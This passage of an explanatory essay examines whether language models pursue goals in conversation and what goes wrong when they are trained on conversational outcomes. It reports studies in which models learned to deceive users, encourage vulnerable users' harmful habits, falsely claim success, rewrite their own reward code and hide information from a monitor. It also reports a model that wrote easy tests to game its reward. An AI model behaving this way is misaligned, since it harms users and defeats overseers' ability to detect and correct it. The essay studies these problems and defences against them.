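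The encyclopedia's writers have beliefs but no aims, so this experiment shows only that a network can infer who is speaking. For evidence about aims, Andreas turns to an experiment in which Lin and colleagues asked a language model questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, the model answered about 38% of them truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful professor raised the figure to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to below 20%. None of the prompts contained information about the test questions, so the model evidently had knowledge that it used only when the prompt suggested an author who wanted to tell the truth.

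*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) similarly distinguishes the predictor from the person it predicts. It describes a hypothetical pure predictor that chooses each output because it is the best prediction, not because of what it will lead to later. Such a system would act with a purpose only when predicting somebody who has one. On this view, the sofa seller's determination belongs to a character produced by the prompt, and a different prompt would produce a different character.

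The charity experiment by Hong, Lin and colleagues provides some evidence that prompts can produce purposeful talk. GPT-3.5, guided only by a prompt, raised nearly as much from real people as the agent trained on the results of conversations. This is weaker evidence that imitation alone produces such talk, because GPT-3.5's training had also gone beyond imitation.

#### What imitation leaves out

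A prompt can give a model a goal more easily than it can teach the model how to achieve it. Even with the professor's prompt, the model got 42% of the questions wrong. Andreas also notes that planning algorithms can search through many possible futures for as long as they need, while a language model does a fixed amount of computation for each token. A model can do more computation by writing out its reasoning first, but it still has to predict how this particular buyer will respond.

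It also matters whether the prompt describes the speaker or the result. Hubinger and colleagues explain that a predictor infers what most likely caused the observation it receives. Suppose that one seller in ten is skilled, one buyer in ten is eager, and a sale reaches a high price only if at least one of these is true. Then 19 in 100 sales reach a high price, and the seller is skilled in 10 of those 19. A prompt that introduces the transcript as a sale at a high price would therefore produce a skilled seller only about 53% of the time. In the other 47%, the model would write an ordinary seller who happened to meet an eager buyer.

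The real buyer may not be eager. Assuming that they are is the same mistake as reweighting whole conversations by their reward, which gives the agent credit for luck. A prompt that describes a skilled seller avoids this mistake, but the model must have learned what skilled sellers do. Conversation-level training could still help, because it rewards whatever works with the people in the training conversations, including tactics that few sellers in the training text used.

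### Sutton's objection

Richard Sutton, who joined Silver in arguing for rewards that come from the environment, doesn't accept that predicting text gives a model a goal. In the interview *Richard Sutton* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggests that a language model's goal is to predict the next token. Sutton replies that a goal has to involve changing something outside the system, and that a model predicting tokens as they arrive has no effect on them.

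Sutton's further reason is that there is no right thing for a language model to say in a conversation, because it gets no feedback on what it says. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, the right action is the one that leads to reward, so an agent can find out whether it was right. Sutton also denies that language models really predict what the other person will say. Patel objects that anyone can ask a model how a user might respond and get a prediction. Sutton answers that the model won't be surprised if the prediction is wrong, meaning that it won't change as a result.

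This is a good description of imitation as a training objective. During training, the next token is already in the record, so the model's guess can't change it. But once the model is in use, its words influence what comes next. If the chatbot offers £40 off, the buyer responds to that offer. We can't tell from the training objective whether the resulting behaviour is goal-directed, just as an experimenter can't tell from watching a rat's training whether it has formed a habit.

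The animal test also gives a reason to distinguish having a goal from learning. A rat that has eaten its fill of pellets presses the lever less even though the experimenter withholds the food, so it is using what it already knows rather than learning from the result of each press. A chatbot with fixed weights could pass the sofa test in the same way. Sutton is right that it wouldn't become a better negotiator after a failed sale, but it could still have been trying to sell the sofa.

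The goal can also come from outside the system. Sutton uses the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. A reader commenting on *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Richard Sutton* argues that these can be somebody else's goals, since an intelligent servant is conceivable. A chatbot that gets its aim from the seller's instructions would be such a servant.

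Sutton makes an exception for systems trained on maths problems. They can have the goal of finding a proof, Sutton says, because the consequences of assumptions can be computed, while the consequences of actions in the physical world have to be learned from experience. The same reasoning seems to apply to conversation, since a model can't calculate whether a buyer will accept £200 in the way it can check a proof. Sutton's objection is therefore most persuasive as a claim that imitation gives a model no reason to prefer what works to what people usually try. A model with that flaw may pursue a goal badly, but it can still have one.

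### Planning a rhyme and planning a conversation

There is direct evidence that language models prepare for words they haven't yet written. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a couplet that began "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" with the line "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found internal activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had begun the second line. They had expected it to write word by word without much forethought and then look for a rhyme at the end.

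When the researchers suppressed that activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit", so the planned word had affected the wording before it. They also added activity for an unrelated word, such as "green", to 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. However, they found signs of a planned word in only about half the poems they studied, so the model may not always plan, or the method may miss some plans.

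In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set out two conditions for planning of this kind. The model must have an internal representation that causes a particular word or idea to appear later, and the same representation must shape the words in between. Being able to read the future word from the model's internal activity isn't enough, because a model that always wrote the same word would pass that test without planning.

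Researchers tested five Qwen-3 models with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an accountant". To choose "an" over "a", the model has to anticipate the noun. The two smallest models always chose "a". Only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that needed it. Amplifying the internal activity for the planned noun made the models that had failed much more likely to choose "an". When writing rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead.

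*What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) found planning in much smaller models. The researchers tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters by changing the internal activity at the end of a couplet's first line. In one example, Gemma 2 9B had written "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they shifted its activity towards words that rhyme with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In another test, they removed the first line and the final word of the second, then had the models fill in the missing word. All the models chose a word with the right rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line had already made that rhyme more likely.

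Maar and colleagues looked for preparation for any word with a given rhyme, while Hanna and Ameisen required a particular planned word or idea. Maar and colleagues' result also supports the imitation argument. They tested models both before and after instruction training, and preparing for a rhyme doesn't seem to require training on preferences, let alone on whole conversations.

A model writing a couplet, however, doesn't have to wait for anyone else's words. Once it has settled on "rabbit", it can choose every word between the line break and the rhyme. A travel agent who asks whether the customer likes beaches can't choose a recommendation yet, because it partly depends on the answer. The agent has to prepare for several answers, judge whether the question is worthwhile on average, and make a new plan if the customer says something unexpected. A model could be excellent at reaching a chosen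 ending and still be poor at judging which questions will lead to a good one.

Researchers could look for this kind of planning with similar methods. Just before a model asks about beaches, they could check whether it represents what it would recommend after each possible answer. If they then suppressed those representations and the model asked a different question, that would be good evidence that it had planned beyond the customer's reply.

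### How fully do models use their abilities?

A model that fails to reach a goal may not be able to reach it, or may not be making full use of its abilities. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two with this measure:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result with the model's abilities − random result)

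A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A weak model can therefore score 1 on a task it performs badly.

In one task, the model was given three, four or five blocks and had to build the tallest tower it could from two of them. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, but the model could learn their heights only by measuring them, and each measurement was typically off by about a tenth. Averaging four measurements of a block would halve the error. Everitt and colleagues first asked the model only to estimate a block's height, to see how accurate it could be. They then simulated the towers it would have built with that accuracy. In an invented example, random towers average 15 cm, the simulated towers average 17 cm, and the model's real towers average 16.5 cm. The model's score would be its actual gain over random, 1.5 cm,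 divided by its possible gain, 2 cm, or 0.75.

The researchers tested eight models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Most fell clearly short of full goal-directedness on this task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the researchers couldn't be sure that these two fell short. Every model took fewer measurements when it needed the heights to build something than when measuring was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, noted that it should probably measure them several times, and then built a poor tower without measuring again.

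Measuring a block is a little like asking a clarifying question, since both take an extra step now and improve a later choice. The models' tendency to measure too little fits the earlier evidence that assistants ask too few questions. It also suggests that the problem isn't limited to conversations with people, although the study doesn't identify the cause. Everitt and colleagues point out that developers may have trained the models to keep their output short or finish promptly. If so, the models could be putting those aims ahead of the one in the prompt.

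The researchers also varied how much the result seemed to matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told "your answer doesn't matter, so why bother". As in the experiment with the full rat, the behaviour changed when the result lost its value. But the second instruction is almost a request to be careless, and people who write such things seldom go on to describe careful work. The sofa test avoids this problem by changing the seller's circumstances without giving any instruction about effort.

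A high score on this measure doesn't show that a model would change course if the goal changed, because a model following a habit that happens to suit the task will score 1. The models ranked in a similar order across four tasks, which suggests that the scores reflect something fairly general about each model. However, all the tasks involved blocks, and none involved a person.

### Does training on tasks carry over to conversation?

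Everitt and colleagues ran their tests in March and April 2025. They tried models that reason at length before acting, but left them out because they often made up the environment's replies instead of waiting for them. In a conversation, this would be like an assistant asking a customer a question and then making up the customer's answer.

As Schulz and Scheuber note, developers now also reward language models for the outcomes of long tasks, so the leading models are no longer trained only through imitation and preferences between single replies. If what they learn from long tasks carries over to conversation, the models could come to pursue goals when talking with people, even if no one trains them on the results of conversations.

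There are reasons to expect some skills learned from tasks like programming to carry over to conversation. An agent that repairs a program has to remember its aim, find out what it doesn't know and change its approach when something fails, as does a good negotiator. Zhu, Jin and colleagues found that training on multi-step tasks mainly improved how well models recovered from mistakes, which would be useful in any conversation that allows a second attempt.

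But unlike a person, a program returns the same error message however many times the agent tries, and it doesn't lose patience. The agent's task also usually comes with a complete description of what counts as success, whereas a customer may not know what they want until somebody asks. Training on long tasks could teach agents to ask too few questions, since the research agents trained on long searches hardly ever asked for clarification.

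A direct test would take one model before and after training on long tasks, with no rewards for conversation in between, and have both versions sell the sofa to real people. Researchers would compare the prices and check whether each version stopped offering discounts when the seller's plans changed. They would also need a third version, trained for as long on single-step problems. Otherwise, an improvement might only mean that the model had become more capable in general.

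Some experiments show that the effects of rewards can spread beyond the task that produced them. Schulz and Scheuber describe a study by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that let them earn the reward without doing the work. The models then occasionally rewrote a mock-up of the code that calculated their reward. They had learned something about getting rewards that applied to a new situation, though developers would not want this behavior.

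An earlier experiment by Schulz and Scheuber tested whether it matters that rewards depend on what a model does. They trained sixteen pairs of identical copies of a small language model. Both copies in a pair carried out the same actions and received the same number of rewards, but only one copy's rewards depended on its actions. That copy later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs, which would happen by chance only about once in 65,000. This is good evidence that experience of control can help a model beyond the original task. But learning a new task faster is very different from choosing the right question for a customer, and the researchers haven't yet checked whether a written description of the same history would have a similar effect.

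## What goes wrong when a model pursues an outcome through its user?

A model that pursues an outcome through conversation can achieve it only by changing what someone believes, wants or does. Under a conversation-level objective, the user is part of the environment, so any change in the user that raises the reward serves that objective, whether or not the user would welcome it.

Suppose a technical support agent earns a reward of 1 if the customer says at the end that the problem is solved, and 0 otherwise. The agent can solve the problem, or it can persuade the customer that it is solved, perhaps by claiming that the repair takes a day to work. In this invented example, repairs succeed 60% of the time, and 70% of customers with an unsolved problem accept the excuse:

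| What the agent does | Problem solved | Customer says it is solved |
|---|---|---|
| Tries a repair and admits any failure | 60% | 60% |
| Tries a repair and makes the excuse if it fails | 60% | 88% |
| Makes the excuse at once | 0% | 70% |

Training favours the second strategy over the honest one. If the developer also subtracts 0.03 per exchange to keep calls short, and a repair takes ten exchanges while the excuse takes one, the third strategy scores highest even though it repairs nothing. It scores 0.67, compared with 0.57 for the second.

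The Bellman equation treats a change in the customer's beliefs like any other change of state. In Levine's support desk example, an algorithm can learn that cheerful customers are more patient. The same algorithm can also learn that cheerful customers accept excuses more readily.

A better measure of the result would help. The developer could reward the agent only if the customer doesn't call again about the same fault within a week, which would make the excuse nearly worthless. But the agent might then learn to discourage people from calling back, for instance by mentioning long waiting times, because whether customers call again still depends on what they believe.

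### Levine's warning

Levine saw this problem in 2022. Listing possible benefits, Levine suggests that developers could train customer service agents directly to resolve the customer's issue, and adds in brackets "or at least the customer's belief that their issue has been resolved". Levine doesn't think all such influence is bad. A good tutor might make a lesson seem more interesting than it is, and a good support agent might persuade a customer to persevere. Levine worries about advertising, sales and disinformation, where agents trained on people's responses would probably be much more effective than models that only imitate.

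As a defence, Levine proposes "dialogue bot forensics", which would infer a bot's goal from what it writes. The idea borrows from inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for a reward that would explain observed behaviour.

A single conversation would seldom show whether a support bot wants to repair a fault or only wants the customer to say it is repaired, because a friendly question serves both aims. Investigators would need situations in which the two aims call for different behaviour. They could compare faults the customer can check during the call with faults the customer can check only later. A bot that announces success too early only in the second case is probably trying to make the customer believe the fault is repaired. Levine described this kind of research as largely hypothetical.

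### Training on users' ratings

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when users' ratings become the reward. The researchers started with Llama 3 8B Instruct, a small model that was already safety-trained. Simulated users rated its messages, and the researchers selected the conversations with the highest and lowest ratings. They then trained the model with KTO, an algorithm that learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. This made the model's replies in the highest-rated conversations more likely and its replies in the lowest-rated ones less likely. The researchers repeated the process using new conversations with the updated model.

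| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking fails, but the user can't see the error | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to do something harmful | Leave out the risks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree strongly, however extreme the opinion |

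Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere except in some of the advice conversations. The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters also learned it.

#### Targeting a small minority

At first, all the simulated users gave high ratings to harmful replies. This is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would prefer good advice. Williams and colleagues therefore ran versions in which only some users rewarded harmful encouragement and the rest rewarded appropriate help. The model's input included a short profile of each user. The profiles of users who rewarded harmful encouragement contained hints that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

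Even when only 2% of users belonged to that group, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits while treating everyone else properly. It also targeted these users when their profiles didn't include the word "gullible" or any similar hint.

An invented example shows why training leads to this. Suppose 98% of users rate good advice 0.9 and encouragement 0.1, while the vulnerable 2% rate good advice 0.3 and encouragement 0.9. A model that gives everyone good advice averages 0.888, and one that encourages everyone averages 0.116. A model that encourages only the vulnerable users averages 0.900, the highest of the three. A developer watching the average would see it rise by just 0.012, although the model now gives dangerous replies to 2% of users.

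Standard tests for toxicity and *sycophancy* (telling people what they want to hear) also often showed no change after the harmful training. When 2% of users were vulnerable, the scores matched the original model's. Sycophancy tests use general questions, so they may never present the kind of user who triggers the behaviour. Newer benchmarks such as *CogManip* (2026) look for manipulation over several turns, but any benchmark could miss the behaviour if its users differed from those the model had learned to target.

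#### Which safeguards failed

Williams and colleagues first mixed ordinary safety training into each round. Even when this made up 75% of the data, it didn't reduce the harmful behaviour by much. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have concluded that the model was safe.

They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. They tried a general instruction, a written set of principles, a five-point harm score, and a version that used the removed conversations as bad examples. These filters often reduced harm, but none worked best in every case.

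In the booking task, the filter stopped the model from falsely claiming success, but the model learned a subtler form of manipulation. One user wanted a film festival pass but had doubts about reading subtitles. When the booking system failed, the filtered model didn't mention the error. It suggested that subtitles can be tiring and that the user might try a shorter film before buying. In *Targeted Manipulation & Deception*, a talk about the study, Carroll compares this to whack-a-mole, because the incentive remains after each form of manipulation is gone. Carroll also says in the talk that every safeguard failed, but the paper describes them as partly effective, which fits its results better.

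Reading the model's reasoning might offer another safeguard. When the researchers let a trained model write out its thoughts before replying, some of those thoughts openly described a plan to manipulate the user, but the model almost always justified the plan as being for the user's own good. A monitor that looked only for hostile intentions would probably miss most of these plans.

#### Was the horizon to blame?

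The therapy and political conversations ended after one reply, so the model learned to manipulate people without looking ahead. It learned this because its score was a rating from the person its reply was influencing.

The advice task did involve a second turn. The model influenced whether the user did something harmful, and users who did it then had a good experience and gave higher ratings. Williams and colleagues call this setup unrealistic, but it shows how a longer horizon can reward a model for changing someone's behaviour. When they extended the horizon to up to ten steps, they found no significant increase in harm compared with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

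None of the users in the study by Williams and colleagues were real, but they cite a study by Jiaxin Wen and others, who found with human participants that RLHF can teach models to mislead the people rating their answers. That study involved factual questions and programming, where less is at stake. Paid raters should also be harder to target than users, because the model usually has no information about the rater and can exploit only weaknesses that many raters share, while a chatbot with memory has much more information about its users.

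### Rewarding accurate beliefs

The same kind of training can make a model more honest if the reward changes. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, measure deception by its effect on the listener. In one task, a model tries to persuade a buyer to visit a house. The house has five features, and another model estimates what the buyer believes about each one. The measure, *belief misalignment*, is:

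(distance of beliefs from the truth at the end − distance at the start) / number of the seller's messages

Suppose the buyer starts by giving each of the five features a 50% chance of being present. Each belief is then 0.5 away from the truth, and the total distance is 2.5. If the seller convinces the buyer that there is a 90% chance of a garage, and there is no garage, the distance rises to 2.9. Dividing the increase of 0.4 by four messages gives a score of 0.1. A seller who lowered the buyer's estimate to 10% would score −0.1. Because the score depends on how the buyer's beliefs change, it rises when a true statement misleads the buyer but not when the buyer disbelieves a lie.

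Twenty people rated the deceptiveness of 60 conversations from four tasks. Their ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with belief misalignment, 0.74 with the total change in the listener's beliefs, and 0.67 with the share of messages that a judge model labeled deceptive. With so few conversations, the difference between the first two correlations could be chance. But both of those measures are based on the listener's beliefs, which supports the general approach of measuring deception by its effect on the listener.

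The judge called about 26% of messages deceptive even though the prompts didn't ask for deception. Instruction-tuned models, which have usually also had preference training, were not consistently more honest. Llama 3.1 70B's misalignment score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, was 0.20 before tuning and 0.67 after it in the house task, but fell from 0.52 to 0.33 in the nutrition advice task. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that tuning discourages misinformation where accuracy is rewarded, but also makes models better at using deception where it helps them succeed.

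They then trained the smaller Llama 3.1 8B on house conversations:

| Model | Success at the task | Belief misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| Standard instruction-tuned version | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Imitation of filtered conversations | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Reinforcement learning for success and low misalignment | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Best reinforcement learning for low misalignment alone | 0.40 | 0.11 |

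The last model's misalignment was 77.6% lower than the instruction-tuned version's. Abdulhai and colleagues report no significant loss of performance, but success at the task was about a quarter lower. Imitating filtered conversations seems better for a seller, since it cut misalignment by 40% without reducing success.

The table doesn't show whether training for sales alone makes a model more deceptive. The researchers trained one version only for success, but its success fell to 0.40, so the training didn't work. Its misalignment was 0.44, close to the starting value.

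This reward also requires someone to know the truth. Abdulhai and colleagues wrote down the features of each house in advance. A support company would have to know whether each fault was fixed, and could then reward the repair directly. It might still want to reward accurate beliefs, because a customer who knows a repair failed can look for help elsewhere.

### The GPT-4o update

Preference training caused a similar problem in a product that hundreds of millions of people used. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, fuelled their anger, encouraged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

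The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI says these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that they can also favour agreeable replies. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of users and more recent data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't publish a comparison with and without the ratings, so it is unclear how much they contributed to the sycophancy.

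Users' opinions influenced the decision to release the model as well as its training. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. But a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it, and it did well on the automatic tests, none of which measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of these positive results and later called this the wrong decision. Users' approval couldn't serve as an independent check, because OpenAI had already trained the model toward what people liked.

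OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. This treats sycophancy as a result of measuring satisfaction too soon, which is partly right. A person who quits a job after an encouraging chat may regret it a month later and would then rate the advice differently.

But a longer horizon wouldn't help with users who keep enjoying an assistant that always agrees with them. It would also reward the assistant for making users more dependent on it, if dependent users report more satisfaction. The company would have to ask people how the advice turned out, as well as whether they still liked the assistant.

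### Removing the credit for later results

One way to limit manipulation over several turns is to stop rewarding a step for what it leads to. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind develop this approach, which they call "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval" (MONA). They want to prevent *reward hacking*, where a model earns a high reward in a way that its designers would reject if they understood it.

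Ordinary reinforcement learning adds an action's expected later rewards to its immediate one. MONA replaces the later rewards, so that each action's score is:

immediate reward + overseer's approval

The overseer, a person or a model, scores each step by how useful it looks for the rest of the task. The developer then trains the model on each step's score separately, with a discount factor of zero. The foresight comes from the overseer, as it does when raters' preferences measure advantages.

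Suppose the support agent mentions early in a call that this kind of fault often takes a day to clear, and much later uses that remark to explain away a failed repair. Ordinary training gives the early remark credit for the customer's eventual "yes". Under MONA, the remark gets only the reward the overseer gives it at the time. If the overseer can't see how the remark helps to repair the fault, training gives the agent no incentive to make it, even if the overseer doesn't recognise it as the start of a trick.

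#### The programming experiment

Farquhar and colleagues tested this on a two-step task in which Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a program and then wrote the program. Another model scored the tests for being valid and correct, but didn't check whether they covered the problem properly. The program's score depended on how many of Gemini's own tests it passed.

With ordinary training, the model learned to write tests that were correct but far too easy, often all with the same answer. If the task were to decide whether a number is prime, for example, the model could test only primes and then write a program that always answers "yes". Its measured reward was high, but its programs did badly on a separate set of thorough tests.

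Under MONA, the model received the same scores for each step, but it got no extra credit for tests that made the program easier to write. Its measured reward was lower, but its programs did better on the thorough tests. The pattern held across ten training runs with each method. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer, so the size of the effect might differ for a model trying its best.

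#### What MONA can't prevent

MONA doesn't stop a model from gaming the score for a single step. If the customer says "yes" right after a false claim of success, the model is rewarded for the claim immediately. Most of the manipulation Williams and colleagues observed was of this kind, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA can't solve sycophancy within a single reply. The model also has an incentive to make a bad step look good to the overseer.

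The protection also fails if the overseer bases approval on what happens next. In a second experiment, a model rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality and then decided whether to lend. Nationality perfectly predicted the correct decision, so knowing it was useful. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality found none.

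MONA prevented this when another model judged only the summary. When the researchers had a fixed copy of the model make the loan decision and used the result as the approval, the hidden signals returned. CollabLLM and similar dialogue methods also score a reply by simulating what follows it. Farquhar and colleagues think that approval based on such simulations gives up most of MONA's benefit.

Farquhar and colleagues cite a proposal by Liang and others to reduce sycophancy by showing raters the simulated result of a reply before they judge it. This should help raters see through flattery, but it also rewards a model for steering the result in ways that raters don't notice. Farquhar and colleagues prefer to keep results out of the approval and reduce sycophancy by other means, such as better tools that help people judge individual replies.

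#### The cost in performance

A model trained with MONA won't learn a good strategy that its overseer can't appreciate in advance. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Expert observers first took it for a mistake. Ordinary training could discover the move because winning at Go is a clear result, but an overseer would probably have marked it down. Silver and Sutton object to human prejudgement because of this limit. Farquhar and colleagues accept it deliberately to get strategies that people can understand.

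Training on judges' predictions could considerably hurt performance in conversation, where judges seem to be poor at predicting consequences. Shani and colleagues found that teachers trained on judges' predictions did worse than teachers trained on finished lessons. Developers could compromise by crediting each step with only the next few rewards. Farquhar and colleagues found that, in a simple grid world, such an intermediate horizon could give good performance without reward hacking even when the overseer's judgement was unreliable, but a longer horizon brought the hacking back.

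MONA's designers intended it for models whose plans people can no longer follow. In early 2025 they didn't recommend it for the systems of the time, whose misbehaviour developers could usually detect and correct. A company with an AI support agent can check the agent's claims against its own repair records, which is probably a better first step than giving up long-horizon training.

### Answering to a role

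*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people's preferences are the wrong target for AI alignment. According to the paper, people form preferences from their values and reasons, and revise them as they learn, reflect or adapt to their circumstances. An assistant that talks to someone for months will help change that person's preferences. An instruction to satisfy the user's preferences then doesn't specify whether the assistant should follow the old ones or the ones it helped create.

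They also identify an incentive that arises when an assistant's total reward is the sum of how well it carries out each instruction over time. The assistant can raise that total by doing its work better, or by persuading the user to ask for easier things. The travel agent could talk a family out of a complicated tour and into a standard package, carry out the new request perfectly, and receive the full reward. Every instruction would come from the user, and the assistant would have satisfied them all.

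One technical remedy is to make the agent indifferent to which instructions the user gives. It would try to do well at whatever the user asked, but would gain nothing by getting the user to change the request. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit that nobody yet knows how to build this into a large system.

They propose more broadly that an AI system should meet the standards of its role, as people expect a doctor or a teacher to. A good assistant, they suggest, admits uncertainty about what the user wants. When a choice is hard, it helps the user make an informed decision rather than pushing for one option. It respects the user's values even when they conflict with a passing request, and it takes other people's interests into account. A support agent that falsely claims success fails to meet these standards, even if the customer is pleased.

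This is less of a break with current practice than it sounds. When raters compare replies in RLHF, developers usually ask them which is more helpful, truthful or harmless, not which they would enjoy more. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore think that RLHF already trains models to meet standards, and that it is misleading to say it satisfies preferences. Users, however, can give a thumbs-up for any reason. On this account, OpenAI's April update mixed judgements about quality with expressions of liking, and the expressions of liking pulled the model away from its role.

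One objection is that people disagree about what a good assistant should do. Some users want firm advice, and others find it intrusive. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that society will have to settle the standards together, and they favour agreements that everyone affected could accept over a simple majority vote. That principle is reasonable, but it leaves open what a developer should do about a disputed case until those standards are settled.

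A more practical objection is that a judge still has to decide whether each reply meets the standard, and the model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. The filter in the booking experiment applied such a standard by rejecting lies, and the model learned to discourage users in ways the filter accepted. Asking the judge a better question removes the reward for open flattery, but training can still reward behaviour that only looks respectful.

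A company also has to apply the standard when it decides which models to release. OpenAI's Model Spec, its guide to how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy when the company launched the April update. But its release process didn't test for sycophancy, so OpenAI relied on users' reactions. OpenAI has since promised to add such tests and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users' ratings look good.
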